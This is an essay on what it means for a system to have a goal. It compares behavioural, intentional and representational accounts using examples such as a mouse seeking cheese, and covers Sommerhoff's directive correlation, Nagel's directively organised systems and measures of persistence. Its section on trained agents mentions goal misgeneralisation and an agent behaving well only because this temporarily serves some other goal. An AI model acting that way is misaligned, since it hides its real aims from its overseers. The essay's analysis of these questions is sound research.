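# Defining goal-directedness by behaviour that persists under disturbance, and the intentional and representational alternatives

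## What is being asked when we ask whether a system has a goal?

A system is goal-directed when its activity aims at some outcome. A swallow's autumn flight aims at a warmer climate, and a homing missile's flight aims at an aircraft. Biologists and philosophers argued about the notion through much of the twentieth century, because living things seem to pursue ends while physics has no place for ends. Machine learning has revived the argument, because engineers now train systems that behave as if they had goals, and people who worry about the safety of these systems want to know what those goals are. To answer them, we need some view of what it is to have a goal.

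*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives a simple example. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. It moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

Suppose the mouse gets the cheese. One trial shows little, since a mouse that moves at random or always turns left would succeed half the time. If the mouse picks the correct side ten times running, luck becomes a poor explanation (the chance is about one in a thousand), and most people would say the mouse is after the cheese. The ten successes are evidence that it has this goal. Whether having the goal consists in such successes or in something else is a separate question, to which philosophers have given three kinds of answer.

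### Three accounts

On the behavioural account, the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese because of how its movements relate to the cheese, both in actual trials and in possible ones. If someone moves the cheese to the other end after the mouse has set off, the mouse turns round. If a barrier is in its way, it climbs over or looks for a gap. These changes are disturbances because each would keep the mouse from the cheese if it did not compensate. A mouse that compensates across some range of disturbances has the goal, whatever goes on in its head.

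According to the intentional account, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous, it is correct to say that the mouse wants cheese if supposing that it has certain desires and beliefs predicts or explains its behaviour well. For example, if we suppose that the mouse wants cheese and believes that there is cheese to the left, we should expect it to go left.

On the representational account the answer lies inside the mouse. Some internal state has to stand for an outcome, getting the cheese, and that state has to guide the mouse's movements towards it. Philosophers who are realists about desire, in the sense that they take desires to be internal states that cause behaviour, belong here. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a precise version from Jerry Fodor. A psychological theory posits beliefs and desires, according to Fodor, if the states it postulates meet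 three conditions: they have contents that the world can match or fail to match, they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. (One such generalisation is that a creature which wants cheese and believes it is on the left will, other things being equal, go left.)

Both the behavioural and intentional accounts rely on things an observer could notice without knowing how the mouse works inside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find the same feature in the wider families of theory to which the two accounts belong. The accounts differ in whether they appeal to the mouse's beliefs. Suppose an experimenter rubs cheese on the left-hand wall but leaves the real cheese on the right. The mouse may well go left. A defender of the intentional account can say that the mouse wants cheese and has a false belief about where it is. A defender of the behavioural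 account has only the movement, the cheese and the outcome to work with, and in this trial the mouse does not move towards the cheese.

Unlike the behavioural and intentional accounts, the representational account requires a system with a goal to contain something that represents that goal. A mouse's legs could be wired to its nostrils so that it turns towards the side where a smell is stronger. Such a mouse might cope with every disturbance an experimenter could devise, yet contain nothing that represents eating cheese. Some philosophers combine traditions, as Goldstein and Levinstein do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which considers both internal representations and dispositions to act in examining the beliefs and desires of language models.

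The terms in this field can mislead because writers use them differently. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel used "the intentional view" for the idea that a goal-directed agent has a mental representation of its goal, which this report calls the representational account. AI researchers often distinguish "behavioural" approaches, which examine what a system does, from "mechanistic" ones, which examine its internal workings. Their "behavioural" covers the intentional account as well as the account based on persistence under disturbance.

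Some philosophers tie desire to conscious pleasure, so that the mouse would want the cheese only if it were disposed to enjoy getting it, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read most theories of desire as making no such link. One can also deny that anything makes the statement true. Okasha describes a projectivist position in biology, on which people read goals into organisms. They do this either from an anthropomorphic habit that science ought to drop, or because it is useful even though the statements are not literally true. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take a similar view of AI. They argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because every measure reflects how well some formal model fits the system.

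### Definition and evidence

"Does the mouse have the goal?" can be a question about what having a goal consists in, or about how anyone could tell. Morton Beckner (1967), in his encyclopedia article *Teleology*, listed these separately, as the nature of the systems that show purposive activity and the criteria by which we identify it. People still confuse the two, as happened in a dispute between Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly instructions in DNA, guides it. Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program. He argued that we judge a process to be goal-directed by watching it, so the definition should mention only what we can watch. Okasha finds this unconvincing, and he is right, because how we usually recognise a thing is at best a fallible guide to what it is. Mayr's definition may fail for other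 reasons, but Nagel's objection does not refute it.

In Beckner's example, a pilot who sees a missile follow every evasive turn has no doubt that it is goal-directed, or about what its goal is, even though he has not looked inside it. A defender of the representational account can accept this and add that the missile's persistence is excellent evidence of an internal state that stands for hitting the aircraft. Someone who holds the behavioural account can also use evidence from inside the missile, by studying its guidance circuit to work out how it would respond to turns that no pilot has tried. The behavioural account needs such evidence because it concerns possible as well as actual behaviour, and trials cover only some of the possible turns.

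The intentional account has a strong and a weak form, a distinction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from the philosopher William Child. In the strong form, having certain beliefs consists in being open to interpretation as having them. In the weak form, the two always occur together, but something else, perhaps an internal state, may be what makes the interpretation correct.

Identifying a system's goal from its behaviour may be circular, because we recognise persistence by reference to a goal and identify the goal by what the system persists in. Beckner thinks this circularity is harmless. When an animal's behaviour looks persistent, the observer guesses at a goal, then checks whether the behaviour responds to conditions that matter for that goal. If the behaviour persists towards something else, the observer tries another guess.

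Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this process ends in one answer. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to hunger, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. The general problem is how to distinguish a goal that consists of certain conditions from one that consists of those conditions and one more. Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and watching what the mouse does. But if "cheese" and "an end to hunger" predict the same movements in every trial that anyone could run, behaviour gives no reason to prefer one description. A defender of the representational account might hope that an internal state stands for one goal and not the other, but Rajcic and Søgaard think the same difficulty returns when an investigator has to say which goal the state stands for.

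Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural definitions because, in a corridor without cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of goal-directedness that gives zero in such a corridor, as it does for any outcome the agent cannot affect. They recommend reading the score as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Zero is correct on this reading, because the mouse's behaviour in the empty corridor provides no evidence of whether it wants cheese. It would be absurd to conclude from the score that the mouse has no such goal, since a hungry mouse does not stop wanting cheese when someone removes it.

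### What training leaves open

Evolution and experience have already shaped a real mouse before anyone asks about its goals. The makers of an artificial agent often do not know which goal it ended up with, even though they started the process that produced it. We need a few terms to explain why.

In machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The rule may involve chance, as in "move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2". In many trained agents, a neural network carries out the policy, computing with a large set of numbers called weights that training adjusts. The form of training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the designers specify a reward, a score that depends on what the agent does. A procedure then changes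 the weights so that actions leading to high reward become more probable, without anyone writing a goal into the network.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those a goal favours. For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability *p* has an expected utility of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, 0.6 for the mouse in the last paragraph, and 1 for a mouse that never misses. Doubling both numbers, or adding ten to each, would not change how the policies rank, so the scale is arbitrary.

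Although reward and utility look alike, a trained agent's utility function need not be the reward its designers chose. Suppose a designer wants an artificial mouse that fetches cheese and rewards it for each piece, but trains it only in corridors with the cheese at the right-hand end. The policies "go to the cheese" and "go right" both earn full reward throughout training, so the reward gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. The policies behave differently only under distribution shift, a change between the range of situations in which an agent trained and those it meets later. If the cheese is on the left, a mouse that learned "go right" walks away from it. Researchers call competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations goal misgeneralisation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be the way to tell "true" goals from spurious ones, because a true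 goal continues to predict behaviour across such shifts, while a spurious one predicts it only in the original range.

Biology has a similar case. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can confirm with artificial lamps. According to Okasha, who corrects Wright on the detail, natural selection favoured the movement for a different benefit, probably the avoidance of predators. Tracking light would have provided that benefit because light happened to vary with danger. The lamp experiment can therefore distinguish what the plankton track from what their movement was selected for.

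We can't work backwards from a policy to a goal without restricting which utility functions we allow. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if utility functions may assign numbers to an agent's own actions, every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. A mouse that twitches would then have the goal of twitching in just that way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only on the strong assumptions that the observer can design the environments and that the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions. An agent may have a goal but lack the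 ability to achieve it. It may also behave well because doing so temporarily serves some other goal, which is the possibility that worries safety researchers most.

### Opaque internals

Looking inside the network seems the obvious remedy, but the internals are hard to interpret. Although the developers have every weight and can record every number the network computes, the numbers are unlabelled, and a list of billions of them doesn't show which, if any, stand for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard call the weights "unfathomable to the engineer". Researchers therefore train probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information, such as the location of a target, from a network's internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues judged in 2024 that reverse-engineering networks was still at an early stage and that behavioural methods were more tractable. By 2026 Arghal and colleagues were using probes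 alongside behavioural tests on an agent built from a language model.

Some artificial agents are easier to interpret than this, at least in part. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", in which a program built around a language model stores the agent's memories and plans as ordinary text. One such agent, living in a simulated town called Smallville, began with a written description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round inviting the other residents. Anyone can read that description, and on the representational account the sentence stating the goal is a decent candidate for a desire, since it has content and affects what the agent does. But the language model that turns the sentence into action is as opaque as any other network, and we can't tell from the description alone what the whole system would pursue in circumstances unlike Smallville.

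Our inability to read a network's internals may be a good reason to use behavioural tests to detect its goals, but it is no reason to think that having a goal consists in passing those tests. Inferring the behavioural account from this opacity repeats Nagel's inference, with weights in place of genes.

### What a definition should deliver

Writers on goal-directedness, particularly in AI safety, come back to five properties that they expect a definition to capture.

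- Not everything can be a goal. If any utility function at all will do, every system is goal-directed and the term has no use, as the twitching mouse shows.
- Ascribing the goal should help us to explain and predict what the system does. The more goal-directed the system, the greater the advantage over a purely mechanical explanation.
- The system should generalise, that is, adapt to changes in its environment so as to go on pursuing the goal. Psychologists have long contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit on this ground, habit being fast, cheap and rigid.
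- The system should be far-sighted: more goal-directed systems take account of consequences further off.
- Goal-directedness should go with efficiency in pursuing the goal, but should demand only a minimum of ultimate success. A weak chess player is trying to win just as a strong one is.

The properties do not have equal standing. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from AI safety, where many of the feared scenarios involve long plans, and neither Dennett nor the psychologists give it special importance. A mouse that cares only about the next ten seconds can still have the goal of getting the cheese. Some safety researchers also disagree with this method of defining goal-directedness. They would rather start from the arguments that goal-directed AI is dangerous and look for a definition on which those arguments work. If there is none, they say, that counts against the arguments. This approach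 would be sensible if the concept were used only in those arguments, but biologists and psychologists also use it, and did so before AI safety researchers.

Generalisation has the widest support of the five, and the behavioural account defines goal-directedness by it. Its defenders therefore have to explain, without using the word "goal", exactly what it means for behaviour to keep matching a changing environment.

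## How can a goal be defined as a relation between behaviour and environment?

Four authors or groups of authors attempted such a definition between 1943 and 1977. They agreed that animals, kidneys and homing missiles really have goals, and that having a goal is just behaving in a certain complicated and adaptable way that can be described in purely mechanical terms. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the approach reductionist for this reason. Nagel called it the "system-property" theory, and others call it "cybernetic", after the science of control in machines and animals that developed in the same period.

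### Negative feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in 1943. Bigelow had been helping Wiener with wartime research on the automatic control of anti-aircraft guns. The paper treats the behaviour of target-seeking machines and hunting animals as the same kind. Such behaviour leads to a final condition in which the behaving thing has a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. For example, a target-seeking torpedo ends up touching a ship.

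They explained this by negative feedback. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 18. The thermostat detects the gap and turns the heating on, then turns it off when the room reaches 20 degrees. The output (heat) changes the input (the temperature reading), which then limits the output.

Feedback removed the old worry that explaining behaviour by its goal makes a future event cause a present one. The heating turns on because of the present gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting, not because the room will later be warm.

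Negative feedback is too narrow a definition of goal-directedness, though. A frog's tongue reaches a fly too quickly for the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used such strikes as examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they wrote in the same paper that all purposeful behaviour requires it. They also described feedback as guidance by signals from the goal, so they used the word "goal" to explain what a goal is.

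### Braithwaite's set of conditions

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite identified goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity, without reference to mechanism. Behaviour is plastic when it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives the example of the apparatus in which psychologists train animals to press a lever. The apparatus counts the presses but doesn't record how the animal got to the lever or which paw it used, so an experimenter who looks only at the count will miss the plasticity.

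Braithwaite's formal version starts from a system in a fixed initial state, such as a hungry mouse in the middle of a corridor. The "field conditions" are the circumstances outside the system that affect what happens next. Together, the initial state and the field conditions determine a causal chain, which may end in an outcome of a given type, Γ. The "variancy" is the class of all sets of field conditions for which the chain ends in Γ. Behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if the variancy has more than one member.

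Suppose the cheese may be on the left or the right, with or without a barrier in front of it, which makes four sets of field conditions. If the mouse reaches the cheese in every case except when the cheese is behind the right-hand barrier, which is too high to climb, the variancy has three members.

Braithwaite could also explain why talk of goals is useful to people who know nothing about mechanisms. Someone who has watched many mice can learn the variancy from experience. If all the conditions likely to arise tomorrow fall within it, she can predict that the mouse will get the cheese, even if she can't predict its route. (Relying on past successes in this way causes trouble for goals that are never reached.)

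But a variancy with several members is too easy to achieve. For example, a mouse that always runs left may be in a corridor where the cheese happens to be on the left. It gets the cheese whether the floor is dry or wet, though it runs more slowly on a wet floor. The field conditions and causal chains differ but the outcome is the same, so the behaviour is plastic by Braithwaite's test. Yet nothing the mouse does depends on where the cheese is. The test requires the outcome to occur in varied conditions, but it should also require that the behaviour has to change with the conditions for the outcome to occur.

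### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical biology*, had already supplied what was missing. His definition concerns three successive moments and four things that occur at them. At the earliest moment there is a variable *C*, which he called the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". At the middle moment there is a state of the environment, *E*, and at the same time a response by the system, *R*. At the last moment there is an outcome, *G*. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to *G*, if there is a set of possible values of *C* for which three conditions hold:

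1. Any change of *C* from one value in the set to another changes both *E* and *R*.
2. Each value of *C* in the set produces a pair of *E* and *R* that, in the circumstances, brings about *G*.
3. No other pairing of those same environments and responses brings about *G*.

None of this uses words such as "goal" or "purpose". *C* is an ordinary common cause. It affects the environment and, by a separate path, the response, and the two effects fit together so that *G* follows.

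Conant and Ashby, who took up the scheme in a 1970 paper on regulators, identify the coenetic variable with the "primary disturbers", the events that tend to drive the outcome away from the desired set. In their example of an airport, these include snow, varying demand and mechanical emergencies. The control tower supplies the response, and the rest of the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. Snow affects the aircraft and, by a separate path, prompts the controllers to respond. The planes still land safely if that response suits the changed situation.

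Suppose a gun is tracking an aircraft that flies along a straight line at 200 metres per second. Positions on the line are in metres, with zero at the point nearest the gun. Radar reads the aircraft's position (*C*), and the gun fires two seconds later, when the aircraft is at *E*. For simplicity, assume the shell takes five seconds to reach any point on the line. *R* is the barrel's setting, given as the point the shell will reach. *G* is the shell bursting within 50 metres of the aircraft. The aircraft travels 1,000 metres while the shell is in the air, so *G* occurs only if *R* is about 1,000 metres beyond *E*.

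| *C*: position at the radar reading | *E*: position when the gun fires | *R*: point the shell will reach |
|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | −2,600 | −1,600 |
| −2,000 | −1,600 | −600 |
| −1,000 | −600 | +400 |

Moving from one row to another changes both *E* and *R*, and in every row the shell meets the aircraft. If we combine the environment of the first row with the response of the second, the shell bursts at −600 when the aircraft is at −1,600, and misses by a kilometre. All three conditions hold. (Strictly, we have to treat positions that are very close together as a single value, because a shell meant for one would also hit an aircraft at the other, contrary to the third condition.)

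Each condition rules out some cases. A gun bolted in one position might hit an aircraft that flew into its line of fire, but its response does not vary with *C*. A gun that swings at random might also hit the aircraft, but its settings do not correspond to the aircraft's position, so it would miss for most values of *C*. If the shell were powerful enough to destroy anything anywhere on the line, the aircraft would come down whatever the barrel's setting, and the third condition would fail. The third condition also excludes the mouse on the wet floor, which runs more slowly there but would have reached the cheese at either speed.

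The definition includes *C* because requiring an earlier common cause rules out coincidental matches between *E* and *R*. *E* and *R* are simultaneous, so neither can cause the other, and something earlier must explain a reliable match. Including *C* also lets the definition cover systems that respond to conditions they cannot detect. For example, a swallow leaves before the cold arrives because it responds to the length of the day. The Earth's position in its orbit affects both day length and the coming weather.

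In the mouse's case, *C* is the experimenter's decision to put the cheese on the left or the right. *E* is the side where the cheese lies a minute later, *R* is the direction in which the mouse runs, and *G* is the mouse's eating the cheese. If the experimenter chooses left, the cheese is on the left, its smell comes from the left, and the mouse runs left. If she chooses right, all three are on the right. The mouse eats the cheese if *E* and *R* match, but not if they differ. The mouse's running is therefore directively correlated with the position of the cheese, with respect to eating it.

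### Relative to what?

Under this definition, we have to name an outcome, a range of variation and a time span whenever we call a response directively correlated.

The gun's behaviour is directively correlated with the aircraft's position with respect to a hit. If every hit brings wreckage down on the fields below, and nothing else does, the same behaviour is also directively correlated with respect to falling wreckage, and the definition gives no reason to pick the hit as the goal instead. A wider range of variation may distinguish the two outcomes. Suppose some targets are drones that burn up completely in the air. The gun still hits them, but no wreckage falls, and the gun does nothing to compensate. This rules out falling wreckage as the goal. If two outcomes would occur together under every possible variation, however, a defender of the behavioural account has to say that no further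 fact determines which one is the goal. That seems acceptable for a gun, though many people would resist it for a person.

**The range of variation.** The gun in the table works for any starting position along the line, but not if the pilot turns after the radar reading, because the turn changes *E* and leaves *R* as it was. So its behaviour is directively correlated over a range of positions but not over a range of turns. Similarly, the mouse's running matches the place of the cheese as long as the smell comes from the cheese, so the range excludes cases where the experimenter rubs cheese on the empty side.

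Whether behaviour is directively correlated with the environment depends on the time span considered. Suppose an experimenter decides on Monday to put the cheese on the left all week, and by Friday the mouse has learned to run left without sniffing. If she had chosen the right, the mouse would now run right. So if *C* is Monday's decision, Friday's run is directively correlated with the position of the cheese. But if she moves the cheese on Friday morning, the mouse runs to the wrong end, so there is no directive correlation over a span of ten minutes. The question of whether the mouse is "really" after the cheese is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a time span. Similarly, an artificial mouse may learn to go right because its cheese was always on the right in training. Its behaviour matches the cheese's position over the span of training, since different training would have produced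 different behaviour, but it doesn't match the position from one trial to the next.

Sommerhoff's definition covers possible variation as well as observed variation, so the set of values of *C* contains ones that may never occur. If the gun fires once, hits, and is then scrapped, it is still true that the barrel would have pointed elsewhere if the aircraft had been elsewhere, and an engineer could establish this from the circuit diagram. For the same reason, a run of ten correct choices by a mouse is good evidence of directive correlation but does not amount to it. Tugby points out that the definition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would happen in circumstances that may not arise. He thinks this gives reductionists their best chance of success, because it does not tie a system's goal to what it has done so far, but he also argues that counterfactual definitions have counterexamples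 of their own.

### Directively organised systems

Directive correlation relates one response to one state of the environment. A human body needs countless responses to stay at about 37 degrees for eighty years, and many threats to its temperature, such as a fever or hard exercise, start inside the body. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel defined goal-directedness as a property of a whole system over a period of time.

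Nagel's definition concerns a system with several parts whose states together determine whether some condition *G* holds. The system is "directively organised" with respect to *G*, during some period, if a change in one part, within a certain range, would end *G* if the other parts stayed the same, but instead causes them to change in a way that maintains *G* or soon restores it. Nagel also required that the parts be able to vary independently of one another, to exclude simple physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

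He returned to the subject in his 1977 lectures, *Teleology Revisited*, using the example of water in the blood. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, is about 90 per cent water. Drinking a litre of water would raise that proportion if nothing else changed, but the kidneys respond by removing more water, and the proportion stays close to where it was. If the blood has too little water, the muscles and skin release some into it. The drinking corresponds to Sommerhoff's coenetic variable and the work of the kidneys to his response, but here the system maintains a condition, and there is no single moment at which it reaches a target.

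Nagel's version therefore treats keeping something constant and reaching a new state as the same kind of achievement. This suits biology, because so much of what organisms do is maintenance. It also counts a great many systems as goal-directed, because all sorts of physical systems have states they return to.

### Plasticity, persistence and disturbance

By 1977 the theory had taken the form in which philosophers usually discuss it. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome. Tugby gives definitions of the terms that avoid any mention of aims or ends:

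- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- It is *persistent* with respect to the outcome if, when disturbances occur within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.
- A *disturbance* is anything, inside or outside the system, that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes.

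A falcon shows plasticity when it flies to its prey from any part of a field, and persistence when it alters its flight because the prey runs or something gets in the way. The body's regulation of heat is plastic because it works in hot and cold climates, and persistent because it can cope with a sudden change in the weather.

Behaviour can be plastic without being persistent. The gun is plastic with respect to hitting aircraft because it can hit them in many positions, but nothing compensates if the pilot turns after the shell has left the barrel. A guided missile keeps compensating until it hits. Directive correlation can express this difference through the timing of *C*. The gun's behaviour matches only variations that occur before it fires, while the missile's also matches variations during its flight. The flight can therefore be treated as a long series of short directive correlations,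 each starting from a new reading of the target's position.

### Is the definition circular?

The definition of a disturbance mentions the outcome, which may make it look as if the account goes round in a circle. It explains having a goal in terms of persistence and persistence in terms of disturbances. If it then explained disturbances as whatever gets in the way of the goal, we would be back where we started. (The circularity that Beckner thought harmless was a different one, concerning how an observer finds out what a system's goal is.)

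A disturbance is something that would prevent a named outcome *G*, and we can name any outcome, whether or not it is anybody's goal. Let *E(c)* and *R(c)* be the environment and the response that result when a variable *C* has the value *c*. A change from *c* to *c′* is a disturbance with respect to *G* if *E(c′)* together with the old response, *R(c)*, would not lead to *G*. The system compensates if *E(c′)* together with the new response, *R(c′)*, does lead to *G*. To apply this definition, we need to know what causes what, including what the system would have done if *C* had not changed, but not what the system is trying to do.

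The test can also provide evidence against a proposed goal. Suppose a mouse is running left towards some cheese, and someone suggests that its goal is simply to be at the left-hand end. The experimenter puts a low barrier in its way and moves the cheese to the right. The barrier is a disturbance with respect to being at the left-hand end, since the mouse would not get there if it merely kept running. The mouse could easily climb over, but it turns round and goes to the cheese. Its failure to compensate counts against the suggestion. We did not need to know the mouse's goal to say that the barrier was a disturbance, so the definition is not circular in a damaging way.

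Tugby raises a related objection that does succeed against a different proposal. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield, who did not hold the theory himself, considered how Braithwaite might deal with behaviour that fails to reach its goal. Braithwaite could say that it would have ended in Γ if there had been no obstacles. But we can't define obstacles by listing them, because the list may be endless. And if an obstacle is whatever prevents Γ, the proposal is only that Γ would have occurred unless something prevented it. That is true of everything, even a stone in a quarry, which would arrive in Paris if we removed whatever prevents it from arriving, including its inability to move itself.

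The definition of persistence uses almost the same phrase but avoids this problem. Woodfield's proviso requires only that the outcome would occur if the obstacles were removed. Persistence requires the outcome to occur with the disturbance present, because the system has done something about the disturbance. The stone does not meet this requirement, and neither do most things with respect to most outcomes.

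The words "within a certain range" could still make the account trivial. If the range is just the set of disturbances for which the system compensates, then every system persists throughout its range, including the stone, whose range is empty. We can avoid this by fixing the range beforehand in physical terms, for instance as aircraft speeds between 150 and 250 metres per second, and then testing whether the gun compensates. Or we can treat the range as a result, as Braithwaite did with his variancy, and require it to have some minimum size. Either way, the claim that the system persists could be false, so the account is neither circular nor empty. But the definitions don't specify how wide the range has to be before a system has a goal, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer will have to choose a threshold.

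### Designers and natural selection

On these four definitions, a system's goal depends on how the system is organised now, so we can describe the goal of a missile without mentioning the people who built it, or that of a kidney without mentioning evolution. As Tugby points out, designers and natural selection help to explain how a system came to be organised as it is, but they are not part of what makes it goal-directed. Many philosophers of biology do appeal to evolution, and say that the goal of a heart is to beat because hearts were selected for beating.

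There are three arguments for leaving designers' intentions out of the definition. First, they are not necessary, because a heat-seeking missile that came together by accident would pursue aircraft just as well as one from a factory. Second, they are not sufficient, as Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950, because a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people though its designer never intended that. Third, to intend something is already to have a goal, so a theory that explained the missile's goal by its designer's intention would explain one goal by another, and these authors wanted to explain goals in terms of something else.

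The last argument does not apply to natural selection, which is a mechanical process without intentions. Whether to omit selection depends on what the theory is for. This one was meant to identify what falcons and missiles have in common, and missiles did not evolve. Nagel also thought that functions depend on goals. He held that shivering has the function of warming us because it contributes to the goal of keeping the body at about 37 degrees. Anyone who accepts this cannot then define goals in terms of functions. But a philosopher who defines functions by their evolutionary history can reject Nagel's account, and could reasonably define biological goals by history too. Leaving selection out is therefore a choice about which question to answer, and I don't think it shows that history is irrelevant to goals. The choice matters for the plankton, because the light they track now is not the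 benefit for which selection favoured the tracking.

Some critics object to ignoring where a goal came from. People have traditionally contrasted artefacts, which get their purposes from outside, with organisms, which seem to have purposes of their own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that behaviourist philosophers and psychologists, cyberneticists and evolutionary biologists all adopted "artifact models" of teleology that cast doubt on this distinction. Defenders of the four definitions could reply that they do not trace the organism's purpose to a maker, since they find even the missile's goal in its present organisation. The reply is fair, but it means accepting that the missile and the falcon have goals in exactly the same sense. If living things have a stake in reaching their goals that missiles lack, these definitions cannot express it.

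## How is persistence measured, and does a ball in a bowl pass?

We can measure how persistent a system is instead of choosing a threshold for persistence. We can then apply the same measurements to things that hardly anyone thinks have goals. The standard example is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push.

### Counting moves towards the goal

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed separate measures of persistence and plasticity, for use on systems that most people already agree are goal-directed. Their measure of persistence compares how often something moves towards its goal with how often it would do so by chance. Suppose it makes *N* moves, of which *G* bring it closer, and something moving at random would get closer in a proportion *R* of its moves. Its persistence is

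*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

A mouse in a corridor can step only left or right, so *R* is 0.5. If 80 of its 100 steps are towards the cheese, *P* is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. A mouse that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always steps towards the cheese scores 1. The correction for chance matters near walls. A mouse at the edge of a grid may have three possible moves, only one of which brings it closer, so *R* is a third. Where every possible move brings it closer, getting closer is no evidence of persistence, and *P* is undefined because *R* is 1.

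Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer the path to the goal becomes when the starting point is farther away. If each extra metre of distance adds *S* metres of path, plasticity is 1/*S*. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese scores 1, and one that runs two metres for each extra metre of distance scores 0.5. Checking only whether something reaches the goal from various starting points would not be enough, because on a line or a flat surface even a random walk gets there eventually if nothing stops it.

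Lee and McShea tried both measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, using another laboratory's recordings. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts them was plentiful at one end and absent at the other. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles to face a random direction and swims again, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into bands. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were towards the attractant, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05 in all nine bands away from the ends of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line.

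The other subject was a person, who put one finger on a metal plate with a grid on it and had to find a heat source underneath by touch. Over 40 runs he first felt the warmth about 10 centimetres from the source, on average. Within that distance his persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Farther away it was mostly between 0.09 and 0.26, still above zero, probably because he kept away from the edges and tried places he had not yet searched. His plasticity was only 0.18, since each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps. (Even a perfect searcher would usually have scored below 1, because Lee and McShea measured distance in a straight line and the finger had to follow the grid.)

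So the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. The evidence is weak, because they also warn that the two experiments were too different to compare their scores. Their thought experiment is more convincing. In it, one person keeps a goal constantly in mind but zigzags, so nearly every step brings him only a little closer. He is persistent but not very plastic. Another person wanders at random most of the time, with rare bursts straight towards the goal, which makes him plastic but not very persistent.

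Both measures can be calculated without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea treat persistence as a tendency to move towards the goal from wherever the system is, whatever brought it there. The mouse that always runs left, whatever happens to the cheese, scores 1 on both measures as long as the cheese is on the left. The measures assume a stationary goal, and Lee and McShea say that a high score does not by itself make a system goal-directed. The measures would be useful for comparing two species of migrating bird, for example, once we know where the birds are going. We have to interfere with a system to find out whether it has a goal and what that goal is.

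### The test for the controlled variable

Some psychologists who hold perceptual control theory have turned this kind of interference into a method. According to the theory, which William Powers and two colleagues first published in 1960, people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to an internally set value. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who turns the hot tap to keep the water at the temperature they want. The temperature is then a "controlled variable". Powers (1979) closed *The Nature of Robots*, a series for the computing magazine *BYTE*, with a simple experiment on a human subject, under the heading "Looking for Controlled Variables".

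The test, which *To Mix or Not To Mix* summarises, goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance, and work out what it would do to that variable if the system did not respond.
3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough not to overwhelm the system, and measure what happens.
4. If the variable changes about as much as expected, reject the guess and try another. If it changes much less, because the system has acted against the disturbance, the guess survives.

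An electric heater with its thermostat set to 20 degrees works harder the colder the room gets. We guess that it controls the room's temperature. On a cold day the experimenter opens a window. If the heater stayed at its present output, the room would settle at 14 degrees, so the expected effect is a fall of 6 degrees. The observed effect is a fall of 0.5 degrees, so the heater has cancelled 92 per cent of the disturbance. The open window should also lower the carbon dioxide in the air from 1,000 parts per million to 600, and it does, so the heater does not control carbon dioxide.

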